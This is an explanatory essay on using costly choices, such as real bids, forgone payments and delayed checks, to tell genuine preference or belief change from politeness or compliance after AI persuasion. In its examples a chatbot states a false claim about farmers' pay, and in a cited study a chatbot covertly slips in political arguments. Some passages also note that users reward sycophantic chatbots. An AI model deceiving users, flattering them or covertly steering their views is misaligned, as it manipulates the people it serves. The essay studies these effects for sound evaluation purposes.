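# Costly choice measures for telling genuine preference change from compliance under AI influence

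## The difference between wanting, believing and complying

A costly choice is a decision in which acting on a stated view requires a person to give up money, time or effort. Behavioural economists use such choices to find out what people want, because survey answers require no such sacrifice and may not match what people do. The same tool may help with the newer problem of interpreting what people say after an AI has tried to change their minds. For example, a woman who opposes universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, might discuss it with a chatbot for ten minutes in a study and type "you have convinced me". She might then mark "agree" on a survey question where she had earlier marked "disagree".

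At least four things could have happened. She may have a new taste, if she used to care more that people earn their living than that nobody goes short, and now cares more about the second. She may have a new belief. Perhaps she always wanted poor people to be secure but thought free money would make everybody stop working, and the chatbot gave her evidence that it doesn't. She may have been polite to the AI, because it had argued patiently and agreeing was a pleasant way to end the conversation. Or she may have been trying to help the researcher, having guessed that a study with an argumentative chatbot is about persuasion. All of these can happen at once in the same person, and they probably all happen in a sample of thousands.

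### Preferences and beliefs

A preference is how a person ranks options, given what she believes about them. A belief is what she takes to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that each belongs to a person and compares one thing with another. Choices depend on both preferences and beliefs. Picking one of two sweets may take little more than liking it better, but picking a university course depends on what the student thinks each course will lead to, so two students who want the same things can choose differently. This is a large part of why the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (2012), denies that choice can define preference.

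Somebody who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may well stop buying it if she comes to doubt this, even though she cares about her teeth as much as ever. Somebody who tires of one mustard and starts to like another has learned nothing new about mustard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both as preference change, one driven by belief and the other by values. For questions about AI influence, it is more useful to call the toothpaste case a changed belief and keep "preference change" for the mustard case, because new facts can undo a changed belief. If the chatbot was wrong about whether people stop working, telling the woman so should bring back her old answer if only her belief changed, but should make little difference if her taste did.

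Some economists would say the mustard case rarely happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and even the effects of marketing are compatible with stable tastes, and that only information, prices and incomes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this can explain every case. Appetites shift with blood sugar and hormones, and most adults remember wanting things as children that they no longer want, which is hard to describe as correcting a factual mistake.

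Changes in belief do seem to account for much of the change that surveys measure after AI conversations. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had several AI models argue for real British petitions under 15 experimental conditions. Where participants reported learning more, their support for the petition also rose more, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). This is suggestive, but politeness could raise both numbers, since people may also say they learned a lot just to be polite.

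### Kelman's three processes

Compliance is saying or doing what somebody asks without coming to want it. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes the experiment that first led Herbert Kelman, then a doctoral student, to distinguish compliance from real change. He gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that went against their views, then had them write essays giving their own opinions. One group was strongly encouraged to side with the message and promised a reward for doing so, while another had much more freedom. The pressured group's essays agreed most with the message. But questionnaires given before and after showed that attitudes changed most in the freer group, even among pupils whose essays had disagreed with the message.

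Kelman soon decided that the distinction between public agreement and private acceptance was too crude. Religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" do change their beliefs, but those beliefs depend heavily on outside support. So he distinguished three processes. In compliance, people accept influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they accept it to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, for instance by becoming more like someone they admire. In internalisation, they accept it because the new view fits values they already hold.

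What makes this useful for measurement is that each process predicts something different once nobody is watching. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, reported the test. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The interviewee came across as someone with power over rewards and punishments, as someone attractive, as a credible expert, or (for comparison) as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that the speaker would not see but that kept him in mind, and one with the speaker neither watching nor in mind. The results followed the predictions:

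| Process | Speaker watching | Speaker only in mind | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (powerful speaker) | New view appears | Old view returns | Old view returns |
| Identification (attractive speaker) | New view appears | New view appears | Old view returns |
| Internalisation (credible speaker) | New view appears | New view appears | New view appears |

If the speaker is a chatbot and the woman merely complied with it, she should give her old answer as soon as it cannot see her. If she has come to think of it as a companion whose outlook she shares, her new answer should last only while she has the chatbot in mind. If she has internalised the argument, she should also give the new answer when a relative mentions basic income at dinner. Kelman cautioned that internalised views do not always outweigh a person's other values. This matters for any test involving money, because someone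 may sincerely support basic income and still prefer to keep her ten dollars.

Kelman's test also can't tell a new belief from a new want. In his account, a credible source works by changing how a person thinks she can best serve the values she has, which is a new belief in the terms used above. So a view that survives in private is probably not compliance, but it may be either of the other two.

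### Complying with the researcher and complying with the AI

The woman in the study had two audiences, the chatbot and the researcher. If she answers on a survey page that the chatbot cannot read, her answer still goes to the researcher.

People will do a lot for researchers. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Martin Orne (1962) described asking acquaintances for a favour and then requesting five push-ups, to which they usually replied "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically answered the same request with "Where?" In other trials, people were given a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each sheet, and the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before they did. These were informal pilots with three or four people in a group, but Orne's explanation has lasted despite the weak samples. He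 argued that participants want the study to succeed, so they look for clues to its purpose and try, often without realising it, to confirm the hypothesis.

The design of most persuasion studies includes one of Orne's clues. When people take a test twice with a treatment in between, Orne wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), for example, participants rated defence spending on an eight-point scale, talked with a chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers tried not to draw attention to the persuasive framing, but after the chat they asked people "to reassess your opinion on public expenditures". At least some participants very likely inferred that they were expected to change their rating.

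Economists call the result an experimenter demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by guessing what the researcher hopes to find. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, judge from recent tests that its impact is probably limited. The effect may also run against the researcher's hopes. Orne suspected that people who see those hopes too plainly lean the other way in an effort to be honest. Whatever its size, the effect is an artefact of the study, and this part of the measured change would not occur at home, where there is no researcher to please.

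Yielding to the AI is different, because it can happen at home too. Social psychologists separate informational influence, where a person treats others' views as evidence, from normative influence, where she goes along to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. As *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) summarises it, normative influence shows mainly when others are watching, while informational influence may lead to private acceptance. Informational influence from a chatbot therefore counts as a change in belief, and normative influence counts as compliance.

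It is unclear whether people feel much social pressure from machines. In a 1994 experiment, a desktop computer tutored people, tested them and praised its own teaching. Those who then rated it on the same machine gave it 5.6 out of 10, against 4.5 from those who used an identical machine in another room, as if the first group were being polite to it. But that comparison involved only about 20 people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 and got 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. If so, they might be polite to chatbots, at least for now.

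Research on conformity is just as mixed. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, people gave an obviously wrong answer on 37% of trials because everyone else in the room had given it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one repetition with robots that found no significant conformity, another that did, and a third study in which children conformed while adults tended to resist. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a stranger earned over $50,000, with advice from one or more AIs. Presenting the AIs as more human-like did not raise the pressure to conform on average, though individuals differed. Guessing a stranger's income is very different from defending a political opinion against something that keeps arguing, so this study is weak evidence about the woman and her chatbot.

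If she did give in to it, the AI had a real effect. Someone who signs a petition or buys a subscription to end an awkward conversation has still signed or paid. An influence evaluation, meaning a test of how far an AI system changes what people believe, want or do, should count this as a change in what she did but not in what she wants, since by her own ranking she would rather have refused.

### What happens to all this in a rating

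Most studies of AI persuasion rely on ratings and a randomised control group. In one recent example, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom-built chatbot in daily life. At the end of the study, one group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position on basic income, while a control group chatted about autumn. Everyone answered the same three questions just before and just after. Because the conversations were assigned at random, the groups should have been alike on average in everything else, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the conversation.

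Velez and colleagues reported the size of that difference in three units. The first was 0.49 points on the five-point answer scale. The second was 0.36 standard deviations, which allows comparison between studies with different scales. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, here about 1.4 points, so the conversation moved the average person by roughly a third of the normal spread. The third was 21 percentage points, which is the difference between, for example, 40% and 61%. To calculate it, they treated one question as a ballot, counted support as a yes and everything else as a no, and compared how many people ended up on the side the chatbot had argued for. All three figures describe the same conversation, though 21 points sounds much larger than half a point on a scale.

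In the same experiment, another group's chatbot slipped in arguments about basic income over eight weeks without announcing any aim. This moved views by only 0.034 standard deviations. The open conversation may have had a larger effect because people knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated theirs, while the difference for the hidden-argument group was 0.13. Some of the larger effect could therefore be politeness or helpfulness. But the hidden arguments were also short and rare, and four in ten people in that group never saw one. Velez and colleagues emphasize this second explanation, though the ratings fit both.

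Randomisation does not separate genuine change from compliance. A control conversation about autumn gives no hint about which opinion on basic income would please anybody, so only the persuaded group feels pressure to agree, and the measured effect includes the result of that pressure. Comparison with the control group shows that the conversation changed the ratings, but not whether people changed their tastes, changed their beliefs or were going along with someone. All three produce the same rating, and participants give up nothing by choosing it.

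Genuine preference change has to meet a higher standard. What a person ranks higher must shift, and the shift must survive a real cost, a new setting, the passing of time and knowledge of how she was influenced. An example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram illustrates why the last condition is needed. A car salesman makes himself like the useless extras he has to sell. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted, and he turns them down because he remembers how he came to want them.

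Researchers have three main tools for applying this standard. They can ask the woman to give up her own money for what she now says she wants. Procedures such as the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method can elicit the most she would give up, which is her willingness to pay. They can also offer her money to act against her new view and see whether she refuses it; the sum she refuses is a forgone payment. Or they can repeat the question or the choice days, weeks or months later as a delayed check. With the first two tools, complying out of politeness costs her money, and a delay gives the politeness time to wear off. None of the three separates a new taste from a new belief, since someone who has only learned something new will pay just as readily as someone whose tastes have changed. To tell these apart, researchers also have to measure what she believes, or correct it and offer the choice again.

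## What a choice with a price can reveal in theory

Economists usually read a purchase as evidence that the buyer wants the thing. After a persuasive conversation, it may also be evidence that she wants to please somebody. A simple model has room for both motives. A person takes an option when

v + s ≥ c

Here c is the cost of the option, v is what it is worth to her in money given her tastes and beliefs, and s is the money value she puts on pleasing someone or seeming consistent with what she said earlier.

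Suppose a chatbot recommends a fair-trade chocolate bar, whose maker promises to pay cocoa farmers extra, and a researcher then offers the bar for $1.00. If a participant buys it, v and s add up to at least a dollar. She may think the bar is worth $1.20 and not care what anybody thinks of her. Or she may think it is worth 60 cents and pay the other 40 to avoid looking like a hypocrite after telling the chatbot how much she cares about farmers. The researcher sees the same purchase either way. s can also be negative, as when she resents the sales pitch enough to turn down a bar she would have liked.

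### Raising the price, changing the setting and waiting

One way to separate v from s is to raise the price. If politeness is never worth more than 30 cents to her, then buying at $1.00 means the bar itself is worth at least 70 cents to her, and buying at $5.00 means at least $4.70. But nobody knows the limit on what politeness is worth to her. It may even rise with the price, since an expensive gesture impresses people more than a cheap one.

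Going from no price to a small one may matter most. When the bar is free, a slight wish to be polite is enough for someone with no interest in chocolate or farmers to take it. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, found a similar problem in experiments where people choose on someone else's behalf, for instance between a safe payment and a gamble. These choices usually cost the chooser nothing, so the answers don't show who cares about the other person. When giving to the other person reduced the chooser's own earnings, selfish participants could be identified. The costly choices were also more consistent and better at predicting choices left out of the analysis. But the cost also changed how participants who weren't selfish chose.

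Researchers can also change the setting. If a different researcher offers the bar in a study with no chatbot and no mention of farmers, the participant has little reason to think that buying it would please anyone. Kelman applied the same logic when he used questionnaires that the speaker would not see. It is hard to reduce s to zero, though, because some people want to seem consistent to themselves, and a new setting does not remove that motive if they remember what they said.

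Waiting should also reduce s, because being polite to a chatbot she spoke to two weeks ago is probably not worth much to her. But v can also change during those two weeks, since she may forget the chatbot's arguments or hear better ones against them.

### Bids and price lists

A purchase at one price sets only a lower limit on v + s. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method is a way to find the total. The participant bids the most she would pay, and then a computer draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the bar at the drawn price, not at her bid. If the price is higher, she doesn't buy the bar.

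Because her bid never sets the price she pays, she can't gain by misstating her value. Say the bar is worth $1.00 to her and every price from $0 to $2.00 is equally likely. These are her gains and losses if she bids too low, truthfully or too high:

| Price drawn | Bids $0.60 | Bids $1.00 | Bids $1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | Gains $0.60 | Gains $0.60 | Gains $0.60 |
| $0.80 | No purchase | Gains $0.20 | Gains $0.20 |
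| $1.20 | No purchase | No purchase | Loses $0.20 |
| $1.60 | No purchase | No purchase | No purchase |
| Average over all prices | Gains $0.21 | Gains $0.25 | Gains $0.21 |

The low bid makes her miss bargains, and the high bid makes her pay $1.20 for something worth $1.00. Either mistake costs her four cents on average.

Four cents is a small loss, and smaller exaggerations cost much less. If she bids 20 cents too high, she overpays only when the price lands in that 20-cent gap. That happens one time in ten, and she then loses 10 cents on average, so the exaggeration costs her one cent on average. If looking agreeable is worth two cents to her, she gains by overbidding. The method therefore removes the financial reason to misstate her value, but only weakly deters her from misstating it to please someone. A single take-it-or-leave-it price is a stronger deterrent, because someone who values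 the bar at 80 cents and agrees to buy it at $1.00 loses the full 20 cents.

Hypothetical bids have no such protection. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four chatbots and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. Nobody had to buy one, so a generous answer cost nothing. The study also found that people reward sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, in short-term ratings. A flattering chatbot could plausibly raise both v and s, since users may enjoy the flattery and want to return it.

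A price list replaces the bid with a column of yes-or-no decisions about whether she would buy the bar at $0.20, at $0.40, and so on up to $2.00. The researcher picks one row at random and carries out her decision. The list is probably easier to understand than a bid because each row resembles an ordinary shopping decision, but it is less precise. If she says yes up to $0.80 and no from $1.00, the researcher learns only that her total lies between those prices.

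Misunderstanding is a real problem with the bidding method. Cason and Plott argued in 2014 that many participants mistake it for a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. Someone who believes this has good reason to bid 60 cents for a bar worth $1.00, hoping to keep the other 40. Bull, Courty and colleagues broadly replicated Cason and Plott's results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (2019). Participants may not notice that they have misunderstood, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they understood. A better check is to have them bid for a voucher that the researcher will exchange for exactly $2.00, since any bid other than $2.00 is a mistake.

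In a study of AI influence, a misunderstanding that is equally common in the persuaded and control groups will not create a false effect, but it can shrink a real one. If everyone bids 60% of what the bar is worth to them, a true rise of 40 cents in its value raises bids by only 24 cents.

People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This gap does not depend on confusion about the rules, according to *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary*, which randomly made people buyers or sellers and used a price list designed to show who understood the incentives. So the most someone would pay to support a cause and the least she would accept to act against it are different quantities, and a researcher should not measure one before the chat and the other after it.

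### A bid that rises and falls

Suppose the participant bids for the chocolate bar four times. The chatbot has told her, falsely, that most of the price goes to farmers.

| When she bids | Bid | Change | Possible reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | $0.70 | | |
| Just after the chat | $1.10 | +$0.40 | New taste, new belief, wish to please |
| Two weeks later, in an unrelated study | $0.90 | −$0.20 | Less wish to please, fading of the new taste or belief |
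| After a correction of the false claim | $0.80 | −$0.10 | Loss of the false belief |

The rise of 40 cents is the figure that a study with no follow-up would report. It could be all politeness or contain none.

The drop of 20 cents is the hardest step to interpret, because the setting and the date changed together. She may never have wanted the bar at $1.10 and stopped pretending once the chatbot was gone. Or she may have wanted it at $1.10 that afternoon and wanted it less later. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some participants to take the unrelated study on the same day as the chat. If they bid $1.00 on average, the new setting accounts for 10 cents of the drop and the delay for the other 10. This test is still imperfect, because people are more likely to guess that two studies are connected when they take both in one afternoon.

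The correction lowers her bid by another 10 cents, which suggests that this part of it depended on the false claim. But if she doesn't fully believe the correction, the false claim may still be affecting her bid. She may also bid less because she again wants to please the researcher, who has in effect just told her that her bid was too high. And the correction can make her distrust true things that the chatbot said. Researchers can partly address these problems by giving the same accurate figure to a control group that never heard the false one. Any remaining gap between the two groups' bids is then harder to attribute to the accurate figure.

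That leaves 10 cents of the original 40. It remained in a new setting, after two weeks and a correction, so it is plausibly a change in taste. It could also come from other things she learned in the chat, or from remembering her earlier bid and wanting to stick to it. Chocolate may also have become more appealing to everybody as the weather got colder. If the control group's bids rose from $0.70 to $0.75 over the same two weeks, only 5 of the 10 cents can be attributed to the chatbot.

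### Separating beliefs from tastes

Willingness to pay depends on what people think they are buying. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using real bids for the use of an AI tool that draws diagrams. Their 577 American participants first watched the tool attempt ten tasks, and the researchers randomly varied whether it failed one, three or five times. Participants then bid to use it themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The reward was the same for everyone, and watching errors presumably didn't change how much participants valued money, so bids fell because participants thought they were less likely to win the reward.

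Beliefs can't safely be inferred from such bids alone. Somebody who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had seen, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. Actual bids were lower and fell by only 6 cents across that range instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their skill or wanted some reward for the effort. They may also have disliked the risk, or kept some of their earlier opinion of AI.

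The chocolate bar has the same problem in a form that matters more for AI influence. Suppose the bar is worth $0.50 to the participant as chocolate, and would be worth another $1.00 if she were sure that the farmers got their extra pay. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they do, so she values the bar at $0.50 plus 20% of $1.00, or $0.70. If the chatbot persuades her that the chance is 60%, the value rises to $1.10. If it instead makes her care three times as much about the farmers while her estimate stays at 20%, the value also rises to $1.10. A researcher can't tell from the bid alone which of these happened.

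It can help to ask about her beliefs separately. If a reliable audit of the maker exists, the researcher can ask her what share of the price reaches farmers and pay her for an answer close to the audited figure. Repeating the chatbot's claim just to be agreeable would then cost her money. Anthis and colleagues used a simple version of this in their demonstration, paying ten cents for each correct prediction of whether the tool would succeed.

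If the participant's estimate is back at 20% after the correction and she still bids $0.80, the part of her bid that depends on farmers has gone from 20 cents to 30. Being sure of their extra pay must now be worth $1.50 to her instead of $1.00. Her taste for helping the farmers has therefore grown by 50%, though her bid has risen by only a seventh.

This calculation assumes that she likes the chocolate itself as much as before, and that how much she cares about farmers does not depend on how likely she thinks they are to benefit. Economists call this kind of assumption separability, and Agranov and colleagues note that separating tastes from beliefs requires it. It can easily fail, since believing that they can help farmers may lead people to start caring about them.

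Paid belief questions also need a checkable answer. A researcher could pay people for correctly stating how employment changed in a particular basic income trial, but could not check their answers about whether basic income would be good for the country in thirty years. A chatbot may well have changed many beliefs that can't be checked. The change in people's choices that remains after researchers measure or correct the beliefs they thought of is therefore an upper estimate of the change in taste, if the other changed beliefs push choices in the same direction.

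### What a refusal shows, and whose dollar it is

A single price detects only those changes in value that cross it. Suppose the chatbot raises the bar's value to the participant from $0.20 to $0.80. This is a large and real change, but she would still be right to refuse the bar at $1.00, so her refusal doesn't show that she was only being polite when she said the chatbot had convinced her. Somebody whose value rose from $0.95 to $1.05 would start buying after a change of only ten cents. Bids, price lists and random assignment to different prices all reduce this problem because they cover many possible values.

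Refusals to donate are even harder to interpret when the cause is political. A sincere supporter of basic income may reasonably think that her dollar will not affect whether the government adopts it, or that paying for it is the government's job. If she refuses for either reason, her refusal is weak evidence of how much she wants the policy.

Wealth also complicates comparisons between people. Suppose a student and a surgeon would get the same pleasure from the bar, but a dollar matters ten times as much to the student. If the student bids 20 cents, the surgeon bids $2.00. If a chatbot then doubles how much each of them wants the bar, the student's bid rises by 20 cents and the surgeon's by $2.00. The average rise of $1.10 comes almost entirely from the surgeon, although both changed equally. A price high enough to stop the student from paying just to be polite may also be too low to stop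 the surgeon.

A dollar matters more to some people than to others, so researchers should not rank people by their bids and conclude that the highest bidders care most. Random assignment helps with this problem, and so does comparing each person's bid with her own earlier one, particularly in percentages. Giving everyone the same sum to bid with, as Anthis and colleagues did, ensures that all can afford to take part, but it doesn't make a dollar matter equally to everyone.

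### Arbitrary numbers

So far we have assumed that v is a definite amount that a careful researcher could find. A well-known series of experiments suggests that it may often be vague. In the first experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students looked at wine, chocolates, a book and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, wrote down whether they would buy each item at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The purchases were real and used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Students with numbers in the top fifth bid an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

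Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of a number that people happen to have just considered. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and choose arbitrarily within it. Once someone has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, though, she will be willing to pay more for a better one, so her later choices are consistent with the first even though the first was arbitrary.

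Others have had trouble reproducing the effect. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) disputed another reported failure, arguing that its data were entirely consistent with the original. The most informative test is probably *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), in which 316 people rolled a die to produce a price, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then stated their lowest selling price. The fifth of participants with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily have been chance.

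Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 studies that used real money. Anchors had a sizeable effect where people could have taken them for useful information, and none where they were plainly random. About a third of the participants in one older study thought even social security digits were informative. Only a few studies have used plainly random anchors, but the pattern makes sense.

It is not reassuring for research on chatbots, because a chatbot's numbers usually do look informative. If the chatbot mentions that people typically pay $3 for such a bar, participants may bid more because they have revised their guess about the shop price, even if they don't want chocolate or care about farmers any more than before. Researchers can tell everyone the shop price before the bidding starts, or keep numbers out of the conversation. They can also ask people to choose between the recommended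 bar and another, since the students' rankings were much steadier than their prices and a preference, as defined earlier, is a ranking.

### If there is nothing there to measure

Some psychologists draw a more radical conclusion. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences as they answer, and so have no finished preference for a researcher to uncover. He compares preferences to the pitches in an old joke about baseball umpires, one of whom insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

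His main evidence is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two about equally often. But when asked for their lowest selling price for each bet, 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Asking for a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a choice draws it to the odds. If people's choices and prices both came from the same stored preference, they should have agreed.

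Economists tried hard to explain away preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the original experimenters were psychologists, then ran their own version of the experiment and still found the reversals. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Plott took a more hopeful view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but need practice and good incentives to discover them. The disappearance of reversals in markets fits this hypothesis, but it fits the opposite view about as well, because people who lose money whenever they are inconsistent will learn to be consistent, whatever they want. A study that trained participants this heavily would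 also be very different from an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

If Slovic is right, delayed checks become harder to interpret. Simon (2008) found signs that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without committing themselves in later ones. A participant whose bid falls back by 20 cents after two weeks may therefore have been sincere on the day, in which case it would be a mistake to attribute the 20 cents to politeness. On Ariely and colleagues' account, early choices may become precedents for later ones, so her bid could also stay high only because she remembers the first one. Researchers can limit this second problem by having some participants make their first bid at the delayed check.

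The best reply to Slovic works even if people have no stored preferences. Suppose everybody constructs a value for the chocolate bar on the spot. Researchers can still randomly assign people to a persuasive chat or a neutral one, have both groups answer by the same procedure, and compare the values they construct. If the persuaded group wants the bar more in bids, in choices between bars, in another setting and a month later, then the conversation has changed how they decide. For practical purposes that is a change in what they want, even if none of them had a price in mind beforehand. If the difference appears in bids but not in choices, the chatbot has probably changed only how people answer one kind of question.

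*Values and preferences*, a review of this debate, argues that whether people construct their preferences depends on what "construct" means. If it means only that context affects preferences, then people always construct them. In that sense, a preference can depend on context and still be real, and what matters is how stable it is across contexts. This argument works less well for topics that people have never considered. Someone who first hears of a zoning rule from a chatbot had no earlier preference for the chatbot to change, so researchers should describe the result as a preference formed under AI influence.

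## Studies that test whether real stakes remove the wish to please

Economists have tried to measure how much people value politeness by openly asking participants to please them, in tasks with and without real money. Most of these studies find that participants change their behavior only slightly, but small sums of real money do not seem to explain why.

### Asking for a favour

Nobody can observe what a participant would have chosen if she had not cared what the researcher wanted. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) therefore told some participants that a higher choice would please the researchers and told others that a lower choice would. If these messages are stronger than any hint the study already contains, the average choice people would have made with no wish to please lies between the two groups' averages.

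In their dictator game, for instance, each participant divided $1 between herself and a stranger. The average gift was 43 cents when the researchers asked people to do them a favour by giving more than they normally would, and 25 cents when they asked for less. Without any wish to please, the average should therefore lie between those two figures, so the wish to please can't have shifted it by more than 18 cents. A third group, which received no request, gave 28 cents on average.

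This reasoning assumes that most people comply with the request rather than defy it. In a follow-up, about 1,000 people made the same choice twice, the second time with a request for a favour. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved in the opposite direction. The other assumption, that the request outweighs whatever people had already guessed, is harder to check because researchers never see the undistorted choice.

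The method also gives bounds for the effect of a treatment. Write a⁺ for a group's average choice after an upward request and a⁻ for its average after a downward one. The true difference between a treated group T and a control group C then lies between

a⁻(T) − a⁺(C) and a⁺(T) − a⁻(C)

The lower figure compares treated people who heard a downward request with untreated people who heard an upward one. If it is still above zero, the wish to please cannot explain the whole effect.

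De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks. They used two strengths of hint. The weak one only stated an expectation, such as "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more". The strong one asked for a favour. These are the gaps between the upward and downward groups in some of the tasks, in standard deviations:

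| Task (with real stakes unless unpaid) | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing keys for ten minutes, unpaid | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys for ten minutes, paid by output | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Reporting coin flips, with money for each "heads" | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Investing in a risky project | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Giving money to a stranger | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Returning money to a stranger who sent some | 0.29 | 1.06 |
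| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.13 | About 0.6 |

Telling people what the researchers expected (the weak hint) changed their behaviour little, and most of the gaps it produced could have been chance. Asking for a favour (the strong hint) moved people much further and produced clear gaps every time, even though both hints changed people's beliefs about the hypothesis by similar amounts. Since ordinary experiments rarely ask for favours, de Quidt and colleagues think the bounds from the weak hints are wide enough for most of them.

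### What real money changed

To test whether people do less to please a researcher when it costs them money, the same team randomly assigned participants to real or hypothetical versions of some tasks. Both groups responded to the hints about equally, and if anything the response was slightly larger with real money. In the dictator game with real money, people asked to give more gave away 15 cents more than people who were not asked, which is more than half of the 25 cents they were paid for taking part.

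In the key-pressing task, by contrast, strong requests moved unpaid participants about 3.5 times as much as participants who earned a cent per 100 points. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimate that pleasing the researchers was worth about 0.2 cents per 100 points, or a fifth of that pay. Pay may have weakened the wish to please, but the paid group was also already working harder and so had less room to speed up. Weak hints did not show the same pattern, though they had so little effect on this task that pay could not have reduced it much.

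One explanation for these mixed results is that the stakes, at around a dollar, were too low. Another is that people who receive money from a researcher feel they should return the kindness, so s in the earlier model rises with the stakes. A blogger on the World Bank's development blog argues that the payouts were trivial and that online participants never meet the researchers or expect to deal with them again. Someone who has received a large grant and thinks her answers may affect the next one has much more reason to be agreeable. In the blogger's own evaluation of a business-plan programme, treated firms over-reported their employment to the government. A study in which people use a researcher's chatbot for eight weeks probably falls between these cases.

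### Studies that find smaller effects

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could make a well-known result disappear by asking for lower choices in the condition where choices are normally high and for higher choices in the other. They ran the test on 236 students, 756 workers on MTurk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs) and 732 people from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. A study of AI influence might use similar tasks. Students bid for lottery tickets with a $10 prize, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, and named prices at which they would sell such tickets. The students also decided how much of $20 to give to a local food bank.

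The requests for a favour appeared in red on the screen, yet they typically moved choices by only about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. Among the students, even that shift could have been chance. None of the well-known differences disappeared:

- Students normally wanted $1.29 more to sell a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning than they would pay to buy it. With opposing requests to buyers and sellers, the gap was still 93 cents.
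- When the researchers matched donations dollar for dollar, the food bank received $8.62 more per student. Under opposing requests it still received $6.20 more.

The one exception was a task about delaying payments. Earlier research had found no difference between two conditions in this task, but opposing requests created a false difference in both online samples. The shift was small, but it can still be statistically significant with over 700 people. This matters for AI persuasion studies, which often use thousands of participants to look for small effects.

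The gap between upward and downward requests was about 0.2 standard deviations in the two online samples here, compared with about 0.6 in the earlier experiments, and it is unclear why. Winichakul and colleagues mention changes in the MTurk workforce since 2016 and better quality checks as possible reasons. The wording may also have mattered, since they asked everyone for a "higher" or "lower" action, which is vaguer than a request to give more to another person. Larger stakes are an unlikely explanation, because the online participants played for about a fifth of what the students did and were not much easier to influence.

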